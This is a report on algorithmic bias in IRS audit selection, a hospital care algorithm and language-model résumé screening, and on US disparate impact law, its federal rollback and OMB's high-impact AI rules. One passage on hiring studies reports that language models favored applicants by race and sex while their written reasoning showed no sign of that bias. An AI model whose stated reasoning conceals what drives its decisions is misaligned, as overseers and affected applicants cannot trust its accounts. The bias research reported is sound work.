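Most of the gap in audit rates arose among EITC claimants. The IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants. Black taxpayers also claim the EITC more often, and the IRS audits its claimants heavily. This accounted for only about a fifth of the gap in the team's main calculation, although the share depends on the method. The researchers ruled out deliberate discrimination as the main cause because software selected most of these returns without data on race.

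They looked instead at what the software was searching for. The main selection program targeted people who claimed refundable credits they were not entitled to. It could have targeted everyone who paid too little tax for any reason, such as hiding income from a business. Ordinary audit records can't show what would have happened under the other target, because the IRS doesn't know the errors on returns it never audited. The team therefore used 71,878 returns that the IRS had chosen at random for research audits between 2010 and 2014. It simulated several ways of choosing which EITC claimants to audit, keeping the total number the same:

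| How the IRS chooses EITC claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection for tax year 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underpayment of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underpayment of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The gap reversed when the model predicted total underpayment. The model finds different errors depending on which amount it predicts. Among returns with the largest credit overclaims, 80% wrongly claimed a child or other dependent. Among those with the largest total underpayment, 86% understated business income and only 27% had an error about a dependent. Black claimants made errors about dependents more often (27%, compared with 16% for others), perhaps because lower marriage rates make it harder to establish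 who may claim a child. The people who understated their business income the most were disproportionately not Black.

The table also shows that prediction errors widen the gap, though the narrow target accounts for its direction. With perfect knowledge of credit overclaims, the gap would be 1.1 percentage points, but with predictions it was 1.75, close to the actual 1.96. One likely reason for the increase is that birth records more often lack the father's name for children whom Black taxpayers claim, so the IRS has more trouble confirming who the parents are.

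Audits of business income take more skill. The IRS spent about $370 to audit an EITC return with substantial business income, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. Under the broader target, the share of audited returns with such income would rise from 3% to 93%. The extra tax detected would exceed the extra cost, but in the short run the IRS would probably have to do fewer EITC audits.

The IRS has reasons to keep some focus on credits. Improper payments are a problem, and auditors may want to deter false claims as well as recover money. The broader target would also produce unequal audit rates, with the IRS auditing non-Black claimants almost four times as often as Black claimants. Elzayn and colleagues answer part of this objection by comparing people who underpaid by similar amounts. The IRS audited Black claimants at a higher rate in every group, so differences in total underpayment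 could not explain the gap.

### The IRS response

In May 2023, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel wrote to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may be audited more than their share of the population would suggest. He stressed that the estimates were uncertain and that the IRS does not consider race. By September, the IRS (2023) had validated the study's general findings. It had already changed how its risk scores use information about where children live, and it promised to cut mail audits of refundable credits substantially.

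The IRS division that handles most EITC audits began 53% fewer of them in fiscal year 2024 (86,521) than in 2023 (183,607), according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). If the cut fell evenly on all claimants, an audit rate of 3.00% for Black claimants would drop to about 1.4%, and a rate of 1.04% for other claimants would drop to about 0.5%. Black claimants would still be 2.9 times as likely to be audited.

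Closing the relative gap depends on changes to the selection model. The IRS introduced a new scoring model in 2024 and planned two machine-learning pilots, one to look for credit errors of all kinds and the other to test concentrating on business expenses. As of May 2025, the IRS had no results on race from the new model or the pilots and had not set a goal for reducing the disparity. It accepted TIGTA's recommendation to define a goal and said it would check the demographics of audit selection every year.

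GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) reported that some IRS risk scores differed by sex and dated from 2001. It also criticized the way the IRS measures success, which counts an audit as having found an error when the taxpayer doesn't reply. The IRS's own research found that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. If planners use those results to choose later audits, they may keep selecting people who don't answer letters instead of people who owe money. The IRS agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations, but GAO still listed all of them as open after its last updates in January 2025.

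Since then, it has become harder for the IRS to change whom it audits. President Trump revoked the equity order that led to the study. IRS audits collected $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025 as thousands of auditors and other staff left, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*, and business audits in particular need trained staff. Pressure to police credits has also grown. *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the improper payment rate on refundable credits rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5%, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025. A Treasury advisory subcommittee had already concluded that outside pressure over such payments influenced how IRS officials designed their audit algorithms (Treasury Department, 2024). In September 2026, audits still fell most heavily on the richest and the poorest taxpayers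 (Hood, 2026, *IRS audits hit the richest — and the poorest*).

### Health costs as a measure of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, had described a similar mistake. Hospitals used a commercial algorithm to choose which patients with complex needs would get extra care. It ranked patients by predicted medical costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

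The researchers studied 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital, using data from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both races. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less each year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the program, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. If the algorithm had treated equally sick patients equally, the Black share of those who qualified would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

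A calibration test would have missed this, because a given score corresponded to the same expected cost for both races. The researchers alerted the manufacturer and worked with it on a new target that combined cost with health. In a trial on national data, the change reduced the excess illness among Black patients by 84%.

### Language models and job applicants

Language models are not built to predict one outcome, such as fraud or arrest, so researchers usually test them by changing one detail of the input, such as the name on a résumé. If the average score changes, the name must be the cause, because the rest of the résumé is identical. These tests measure discrimination between individuals and are separate from tests of political slant.

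The results have been mixed. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan used three models to rank resumes by how closely they matched a job description. The models significantly favored white-associated names in 85% of the comparisons and female names in only 11%. These are percentages of statistical tests, not applicants, so they don't show how much any one applicant's chances changed.

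For *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but gave Black men lower scores. At a typical cutoff, the differences would change the probability of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. An audit that compared applicants only by race or only by gender could miss the penalty for Black men, because the advantage for Black women would partly offset it in the average.

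David Rozado also found a preference for women in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025). He gave 22 models pairs of résumés for 70 professions, with a male name on one résumé in each pair and a female name on the other, then swapped the names in a second trial. The models chose the candidate with the female name 56.9% of the time. They also tended to choose the candidate listed first, which is unfair to individuals but unrelated to any protected trait.

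Small changes to a test can affect whether models show bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that leading models showed little or no bias when given a simple prompt that warned against discrimination. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the best candidates, the models favored Black over white applicants and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. This happened even when the only clue to an applicant's demographics was something like the college they had attended, and the models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias.

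Karvonen and Marks largely removed the effect by finding and neutralizing the patterns inside a model that represent race and sex. This usually brought the difference below 1%. An agency can do this only with access to the model's internal workings, which vendors of closed models seldom give.

These experiments give reason not to assume that a model will always disadvantage the same groups that people have in the past. A preference for Black or female applicants is still unequal treatment of otherwise identical people. The experiments used invented applications, and developers have since replaced the models with newer ones, so the results may not apply to products on sale in late 2026. An agency would have to run the same name-swapping test on its own model, with its own prompt and job descriptions.

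### Comparisons with human decisions

Whether an algorithm's bias is a reason to reject it depends partly on how people would do the same job. Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US employers for *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). Employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than those with distinctively white names. This gap is about the size of the hiring differences An and colleagues found in language models, although the employers were deciding whether to reply and the models were scoring résumés.

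Some algorithms could make better decisions than people. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on bail cases in New York City, where judges had to decide whether a defendant was likely to miss a court date. They estimated that following the model could cut missed court dates by about 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by about 42% without more missed dates. The city could achieve such gains while also reducing racial disparities in who is jailed.

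That result comes from a simulation. It faces the same difficulty as the IRS study, because nobody knows whether the defendants whom judges jailed would have returned to court if released. The researchers addressed this by comparing strict and lenient judges who heard similar cases. They did not show that judges would follow the model's predictions.

A 2011 Kentucky law made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, but let judges depart from it if they gave a reason. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright found that judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. Judges' discretion therefore made the system less equal than it would have been if they had followed the default.

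Reviewers who would choose fairly on their own can also pass on an AI system's bias by agreeing with it too readily. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations, some with advice from a simulated AI system. People who had no advice, or advice without a racial preference, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the advice favored one race, participants followed it up to 90% of the time.

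In face recognition, reviewers often have to find a match in a list of lookalikes. Investigators can set the threshold to zero so the software returns a fixed number of candidates, such as 50, for every search. Grother and colleagues note that gaps in the algorithm's false positive rate then no longer matter, because the list is always the same length and the outcome depends on the reviewer. White, Dunn and colleagues tested people on this task in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), using a system that screens passport applications. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specially trained examiners did 20 percentage points better.

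## Disparate impact

Software that had no data on race selected most of the tax returns behind the IRS's racial audit gap, and nobody seems to have intended the gap. The main way to challenge such a gap in US law is the doctrine of disparate impact, which forbids rules that are neutral on their face but harm a protected group without justification, even if nobody intended the harm. The Supreme Court adopted the doctrine for hiring in 1971. Federal agencies have been abandoning it since April 2025.

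Disparate impact occurs when a requirement disproportionately excludes people with a protected trait, whether or not anyone intended it to. For example, a warehouse company's demand for a high school diploma can be illegal if people can do the job equally well without one and a smaller share of Black applicants have diplomas. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, such as when a manager throws away applications from Black people or a programmer makes the hiring software deduct points for race.

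A statistical gap alone is not illegal. A hospital that hires only qualified surgeons may reject a larger share of one group than another, but it has an obvious reason for the requirement. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on President Trump's order against the doctrine describes disparate impact as the theory that unequal outcomes "indicate unlawful discrimination, even without discriminatory intent or policies". That description omits the employer's right to justify the practice.

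### From Griggs to the 1991 act

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), Black workers challenged a North Carolina electricity company that required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for its better jobs. In the state, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and white employees who started before the diploma rule did well without a diploma. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled for the workers under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on job discrimination. It held that Congress had aimed the act at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

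The Court made such cases harder to win in *Wards Cove* (1989), which concerned an Alaskan salmon cannery with mostly white staff in the skilled jobs and mostly nonwhite staff on the canning lines. Workers now had to identify the specific practice that caused a gap, and they also had to prove that the employer's justification was inadequate. Congress moved the burden of justification back to the employer in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, and wrote disparate impact into Title VII. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that is hostile to the doctrine, describes the three steps that a case now follows:

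1. **Impact.** The worker identifies a specific practice and shows that it causes disproportionate harm to people of a certain race, color, religion, sex or national origin.
2. **Business necessity.** The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. **Less discriminatory alternative.** If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller impact.

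### A hiring model in court

Suppose 1,000 white people and 1,000 Black people apply to the warehouse company. A model scores their applications, and the company interviews the 600 white and 400 Black applicants who score above a threshold.

A rejected applicant would first have to show that the model caused the gap in hiring rates between groups, rather than something else, such as where the company advertised. Identifying one faulty input among hundreds could be impossible, but the Civil Rights Act of 1991 lets a court treat a whole decision process as one practice if the applicant shows that its parts cannot be separated for analysis.

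The company would then have to show that the scores relate to job performance. It could do so if high-scoring employees packed more orders correctly than low-scoring ones. It would have a weaker defense if the scores only reflected which applicants past managers liked. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the old question of whether a screening device measures what the job requires is well suited to AI. The EEOC enforces Title VII against private employers.

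Finally, suppose most of the gap comes from one input, the number of months an applicant has been out of work. A version of the model without that input predicts performance just as well and lets through 57% of white and 50% of Black applicants. If the company refuses to switch, it can lose the case even though its original model was job related.

### The four-fifths rule

In their 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the EEOC and three other agencies gave employers a quick test for adverse impact, called the four-fifths rule. The agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. A warehouse company's model that selects 40% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants fails the test because the ratio is 40/60, or about 67%.

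The rule takes no account of how many people applied. Statisticians therefore also measure a gap in standard errors, which show how much a difference would vary by chance:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, p is the selection rate for both groups combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group. Courts often look for a z of about 2 or 3.

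| Selected in each group | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 and 600 of 1,000 | 0.67 | Fails | 8.9 |
| 4 and 6 of 10 | 0.67 | Fails | 0.9 |
| 8,800 and 9,000 of 10,000 | 0.98 | Passes | 4.5 |
| 800 and 980 of 1,000 | 0.82 | Passes | 12.9 |

The gap between 4 of 10 and 6 of 10 could easily be luck, but the gap between 88% and 90% almost certainly isn't. A gap that large would arise less than once in 100,000 trials if the groups had the same underlying chance of selection. Whether it matters in practice is a separate question, but it means 200 extra rejections among 10,000 people. The guidelines let agencies act on a gap smaller than the rule's limit if it is both statistically and practically significant, so passing the rule doesn't guarantee that an employer is safe from action.

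The last row of the table shows that the rule is lenient when a system accepts most people. The employer rejects 20% of one group and 2% of the other, a tenfold difference, and still passes. The benefits agency's fraud model would pass for the same reason if the rule applied to benefits. It does not flag 86.5% of group A's claims and 74% of group B's, a ratio of 0.86, but it flags honest claimants in group B twice as often as those in group A.

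### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

The third step has a long history in lending. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), referred to an "effects test" from 1977 until 2026. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, quotes the old official commentary. Under that commentary, a lender could break the law through a practice with a disproportionate effect unless the practice met a legitimate business need that less disparate means could not reasonably achieve as well.

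Machine learning makes such means easier to find, because many combinations of inputs can predict default about equally well. A lender begins with its most accurate model and compares approval rates by race. Outside mortgages it usually can't ask applicants their race, so it estimates race from surnames and addresses, much as the Treasury researchers did for the IRS. It then trains many more versions, leaving out one input at a time or adding a penalty to the quantity that the training process minimizes:

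prediction error + λ × gap in approval rates

When λ is zero, the software cares only about accuracy. A larger λ makes it accept more errors in return for a smaller gap. The lender might end up with a choice like this one, with invented numbers:

| Version | Accuracy | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80.0% | 60% | 42% | 0.70 |
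| Without time at current address | 79.9% | 59% | 48% | 0.81 |
| With a large penalty | 76.0% | 56% | 54% | 0.96 |

Accuracy here is how often the model gives a borrower who defaulted a worse score than one who repaid. Leaving out time at current address cuts the gap from 18 to 11 points with almost no loss of accuracy, so the lender would struggle to defend the original model. The lender could fairly argue that the version with the large penalty is not equally effective, because it would lead to more bad loans. The old Regulation B did not specify exactly how much accuracy a lender had to give up.

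### Ricci and the use of race

A company can commit disparate treatment by trying to reduce disparate impact. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters written exams for promotion. On the exam for captain, 64% of white and 37.5% of Black candidates passed, a ratio of 0.59. The city feared a disparate impact suit and threw out the results, and the firefighters who had done well sued. The Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4. It held that an employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would lose a disparate impact case before it takes such a step because of race, and that a statistical gap alone is not enough.

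For an employer with a hiring model, the risk depends on what it does with information about race:

- **Adjusting scores.** The 1991 act prohibits employers from adding points or using a different cutoff by race on employment tests. The warehouse company could not lower its threshold for Black applicants.
- **Discarding results.** If the company scored everyone and then cancelled the round because too few Black applicants had passed, it would be in much the same position as New Haven.
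- **Choosing a model in advance.** The majority in *Ricci* accepted that an employer may think about how to design a test that gives everyone a fair opportunity before it gives the test. Dropping a useless input fits this description well. A penalty during training is riskier, because racial data then influence every weight in the model, even though the finished model never receives an applicant's race.

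The Office of Legal Counsel takes a stricter view, arguing that even race-neutral measures amount to intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, the lender could not drop time at current address as a factor in order to close the gap. This is hard to reconcile with the 1991 act, in which Congress made employers liable for refusing an equally effective alternative with less impact. The Office includes that rule in its own account of the law.

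The Mortgage Bankers Association makes a similar complaint in its lawsuit to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that the rule pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026).

### The federal withdrawal

On 23 April 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". He told agencies to make enforcing it a low priority and told the attorney general to start repealing regulations based on it. He could not repeal the 1991 act, but he could decide how hard the executive branch would enforce it. *Trump's Executive Order*, a rebuttal by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of advocacy groups, adds that the order pushed agencies to drop pending cases and ask courts to lift existing settlements.

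The first major repeal concerned Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money. In a rule that took effect on 10 December 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) repealed its ban on running programs in ways that "have the effect of" discriminating. It invited no public comments, relying on the exception for rules on grants, benefits and contracts. The department acknowledged that it had enforced the ban only sporadically since 2001. It had just over 100 active Title VI investigations and reviews from fiscal 2020 to 2024, compared with about 21,600 awards made in four years, and did not track how many of those investigations and reviews dealt only with disparate impact.

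Title VI would cover a state agency that used the fraud model with federal money, but not a federal agency that used it to pay its own benefits. Even before 2025, claimants could not sue the state agency for disparate impact under Title VI, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private plaintiffs cannot enforce the disparate impact regulations. Only the federal department that provided the money could enforce them. Once a department repeals its regulation, no one can bring a Title VI disparate impact claim against the programs it funds.

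Five months before the repeal, Attorney General Pam Bondi had recommended that recipients of federal money evaluate the racial impact of "facially neutral" criteria. The law firm Pillsbury's commentary *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* describes this recommendation as in tension with the repeal. A recipient who followed Bondi's advice would make much the same calculation as an analyst looking for disparate impact.

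The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), under acting director Russell Vought, who also signed OMB's M-25-21, removed the effects test from Regulation B in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. The bureau adopted the change as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. It had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). A lender still breaks the new rule if it intentionally uses a neutral criterion as a stand-in for race, but not if its model comes to rely on the same stand-in without the lender intending it.

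The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which enforces the Fair Housing Act, proposed on 14 January 2026 to delete its 2013 disparate impact regulations (HUD, 2026). The rule was still a proposal in late April, when Lehman (2026) explained in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* that courts would have to assess disparate impact claims without guidance from the regulations. HUD had also decided to prioritize cases of intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*.

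The EEOC has withdrawn from disparate-impact enforcement in stages. In September 2025, it told its staff to close complaints that rested only on disparate impact. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, then asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether the doctrine was constitutional as the commission applied it, and on 9 June 2026 the office answered that it was not. Three weeks later the EEOC rescinded two nearly 40-year-old documents, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026) reports that in October the commission voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records.

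The commission has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The law firm Ogletree noted that the official agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Employers would then lose the four-fifths rule and the agencies' advice on how to validate a test. On 8 December the EEOC voted to stop requiring tens of thousands of companies to report their workforce demographics, according to the Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement for companies* (2026). Investigators could use those reports to decide what to examine, although the reports could not show whom a hiring model had rejected.

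Other agencies followed over the summer:

- **Transportation.** In June the department said it was rescinding the part of its civil rights regulations that covered disparate impact, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).
- **Education.** The department will treat school policies as discriminatory only when the discrimination is intentional, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported in July.
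- **Consumer protection.** In August the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate impact cases, which it considers beyond its authority, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

### The administration's case

The administration's argument, as the Department of Justice and the Office of Legal Counsel present it, has four premises:

1. The civil rights statutes forbid discrimination "because of" or "on the ground of" race. These words refer to the reason for a decision, so they do not cover a neutral rule that nobody adopted for a racial reason.
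2. An agency may not use a regulation to forbid what the statute permits.
3. The Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results. The government may not treat people differently by race, or press others to do so, unless it passes "strict scrutiny", which requires a compelling purpose and a narrowly tailored method.
4. Nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another. An employer who could be liable for any gap will therefore manage its numbers by race.

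The Justice Department concludes that disparate impact should be removed from Title VI. For Title VII, its Office of Legal Counsel concludes that the doctrine should cover only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

The first two premises are strongest for Title VI. In *Sandoval*, the Supreme Court called it "beyond dispute" that the statute prohibits only intentional discrimination, and assumed without deciding that the disparate impact regulations were valid. ECOA is harder to judge. The CFPB points out that ECOA lacks the Fair Housing Act's language on effects, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*. The textual argument fails for Title VII because Congress put disparate impact into the statute in 1991.

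The Office of Legal Counsel therefore relies on the Constitution to narrow Title VII. It reads "business necessity" to mean that a practice need only be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and it presumes that background checks and aptitude tests are related to the job. This reading would probably have let Duke Power win *Griggs*, since the company said its requirements would improve the overall quality of its workforce. But Congress stated in 1991 that it was restoring the meaning of business necessity from *Griggs*. Congress also put the burden of proof on the employer, and a presumption in the employer's favor largely removes that burden.

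The premise about pressure has some support. In *Wards Cove*, the Court warned that many employers would have no practical option except quotas if statistics alone could establish a case. But under the three steps, statistics alone don't make an employer liable. The warehouse company may keep a model with a ratio of 0.67 if the scores predict performance and no equally good alternative exists. Proving this takes time and money, though, so a small company might find it cheaper to even out its numbers. New Haven did something similar when it threw out its exam, although the Supreme Court found that its fear of losing a lawsuit was not well founded.

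The Supreme Court has not held disparate impact unconstitutional. Justice Antonin Scalia raised the possibility in a separate opinion in *Ricci*, but in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) the Court allowed such claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Office of Legal Counsel also cites *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Court objected to making states discriminate by race. If the Court extended this reasoning from states to employers, it could accept much of the administration's third premise.

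### The case for the doctrine

Supporters of disparate impact argue that intent is hard to prove, because people who discriminate on purpose seldom admit it and can pick a neutral rule that has the same effect. Duke Power, which had kept Black workers in its lowest-paid department, introduced its aptitude tests on 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect. The lower courts still found no discriminatory purpose behind the requirements.

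The Justice Department considered this objection when it repealed its Title VI rule, and replied that agencies and private plaintiffs can still use data on outcomes as evidence of intentional discrimination. That is a reasonable answer when someone is hiding a discriminatory motive, but it does not help when the disparity is unintentional. For example, the data on the hospital algorithm that used medical costs as a proxy for illness showed a large racial gap, but they could not prove intent because nobody had intended the gap.

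A model that learns from past decisions is especially likely to produce this kind of case. If managers at the warehouse company favored white applicants for years, the model may learn to select for whatever those applicants had in common, even if the current managers want to be fair. If the law barred only disparate treatment, the company would have little legal reason to check for this. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) makes a similar argument about lenders' algorithms.

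The other main argument is precedent. Congress left *Griggs* in place for 20 years and then wrote its principle into Title VII. For ECOA, NCLC cites 1970s congressional reports that endorsed the effects test, nearly 50 years of Regulation B, and a 1994 policy statement in which the main lending regulators accepted disparate-impact claims. It also argues that ECOA's phrase "on the basis of" is compatible with *Griggs*. This history makes it hard to dismiss the doctrine as a recent invention. But in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to agencies, so neither the old nor the new Regulation B can settle what ECOA means.

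### Court challenges and the law still in force

Two groups of plaintiffs are asking courts to overturn the CFPB's rule. One group sued in Washington on 27 May 2026 (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). It consists of NFHA, the community group Rise Economy, and BLDS and SolasAI, two firms that help lenders test their models for disparities. The law blog Consumer Finance Monitor reports that this group didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so lenders have been operating under it since July. The two sides are to finish their written arguments by 12 January 2027. According to the blog, the dispute is likely to reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB.

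The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit in federal district court in Boston on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims under several laws:

| Law | Basis for disparate impact | Private suits in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
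| Title VII (jobs) | The statute itself, since 1991 | Yes |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Supreme Court, 2005 | Yes for employees; two appeals courts exclude applicants |
| Fair Housing Act, including mortgages | Supreme Court, 2015 | Yes |
| ECOA (credit) | Disputed | Only if a court rejects the CFPB's reading |
| Title VI (federally funded programs) | Regulations that departments are repealing | No, since 2001 |

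Many states have their own laws, and in September 2026 fourteen attorneys general promised to keep enforcing civil rights protections, according to Smith (2026) in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*.

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion binds only the EEOC, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains, and an employer that relied on it could still lose in court. But private suits are a limited substitute for federal enforcement. A rejected applicant may not know that a model made the decision, and can't see how it treated other applicants. Courts can award back pay and order the employer to change the practice, but Title VII allows punitive damages or damages for distress only when the discrimination was intentional.

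### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known private suit over a hiring model is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software, which many large employers use. Every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in California in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

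In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled in Mobley v. Workday that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer delegates applicant screening to it. She dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination but allowed his disparate impact claims to proceed. The EEOC had filed a brief supporting Mobley, arguing that the law could cover a company like Workday.

Lin let the age claim proceed as a collective action in May 2025. People aged 40 and over could ask to join if they had applied through Workday since September 2020 and its tools had not recommended them. Workday reported that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, so the group could be very large. The company objected that its customers used different settings and had different jobs to fill. Lin replied that the applicants shared a central question, whether Workday's recommendation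 system disadvantaged older people. In July 2025 she expanded the group to include applicants whom employers had screened with HiredScore, an AI product Workday had bought.

These rulings did not decide whether the tools have a disparate impact. To answer that, the applicants' experts need data on the ages of the people the tools recommended. Even if the experts find a disparity, Workday can defend itself by showing that the tools relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier to prove than business necessity.

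## High-impact AI

OMB requires federal agencies to do some testing before they use an AI system, but only if the system is "high-impact AI". For example, an agency that classifies its fraud-detection model as high-impact must test it, assess its effects, monitor it and let claimants appeal. None of these duties apply if the agency decides that the model is not high-impact. Friedler (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, calls OMB's AI memos "intermediate instruments", which turn broad principles into procedures that agencies can carry out.

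### The definition and the presumed categories

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action, and that decision or action has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on at least one of these:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
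- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, such as high-value property and classified information

The effect is often easy to establish. For example, freezing a payment or rejecting a job application has a material effect. Most disputes are about the phrase "a principal basis", which Vought does not define.

The system must also count as AI. Software that only follows rules written by people does not count, but no system is excluded for being too simple. The prison risk tool PATTERN probably counts because its developers fitted its points to data, even though anyone can work out a score by hand. If an official wrote a rule that froze payments to everyone who changed bank accounts twice in a month, the memo would not cover it, even if it hurt many honest claimants.

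Vought lists fifteen categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact:

| Area | Presumed high-impact uses |
|---|---|
| Physical safety (five categories) | Safety-critical functions of infrastructure and emergency services; robots and vehicles that could seriously injure people; attack or active defense that could do so; hazardous chemicals and biological agents; design and testing of equipment that would be dangerous if it failed |
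| Health | Medical devices, diagnosis and treatment; allocation of care under public insurance; control of insurance costs |
| Security and trade (two) | Access to government facilities; enforcement of sanctions and export controls |
| Speech | Blocking or hiding protected speech |
| Policing and identification (two) | Risk scores, identification of suspects, face matching, social media monitoring, and decisions on bail, sentencing and parole; searches for a face or other biometric in public places |
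| Immigration | Risk assessments of foreign nationals who seek to enter or stay |
| Benefits and services | Applications, continued eligibility, fraud detection and penalties |
| Federal jobs | Screening, hiring, pay, promotion, discipline and dismissal |
| Translation | Translation where the responses are legally binding or directly inform a decision |

The fraud model belongs under benefits, and PATTERN under policing.

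The presumption is partly circular. In the introduction to the list, Vought limits the presumption to AI that "serves as a principal basis" for an agency's decision or action. Read literally, this means an official must settle the hardest part of the definition before the presumption applies. Elsewhere he writes that uses in the listed categories are "automatically presumed" to be high-impact. This second reading makes more sense, because otherwise the list would have little effect.

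To rebut the presumption, an "appropriate agency official" must notify the chief AI officer in writing that the use does not meet the definition. The chief AI officer can overrule that finding at any time and must give it to OMB on request. The agency must also publish a summary of the finding and its justification, as far as law and policy allow. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to list each high-impact use individually in their AI inventories, even when it relies on common commercial tools that would otherwise be exempt from individual listing.

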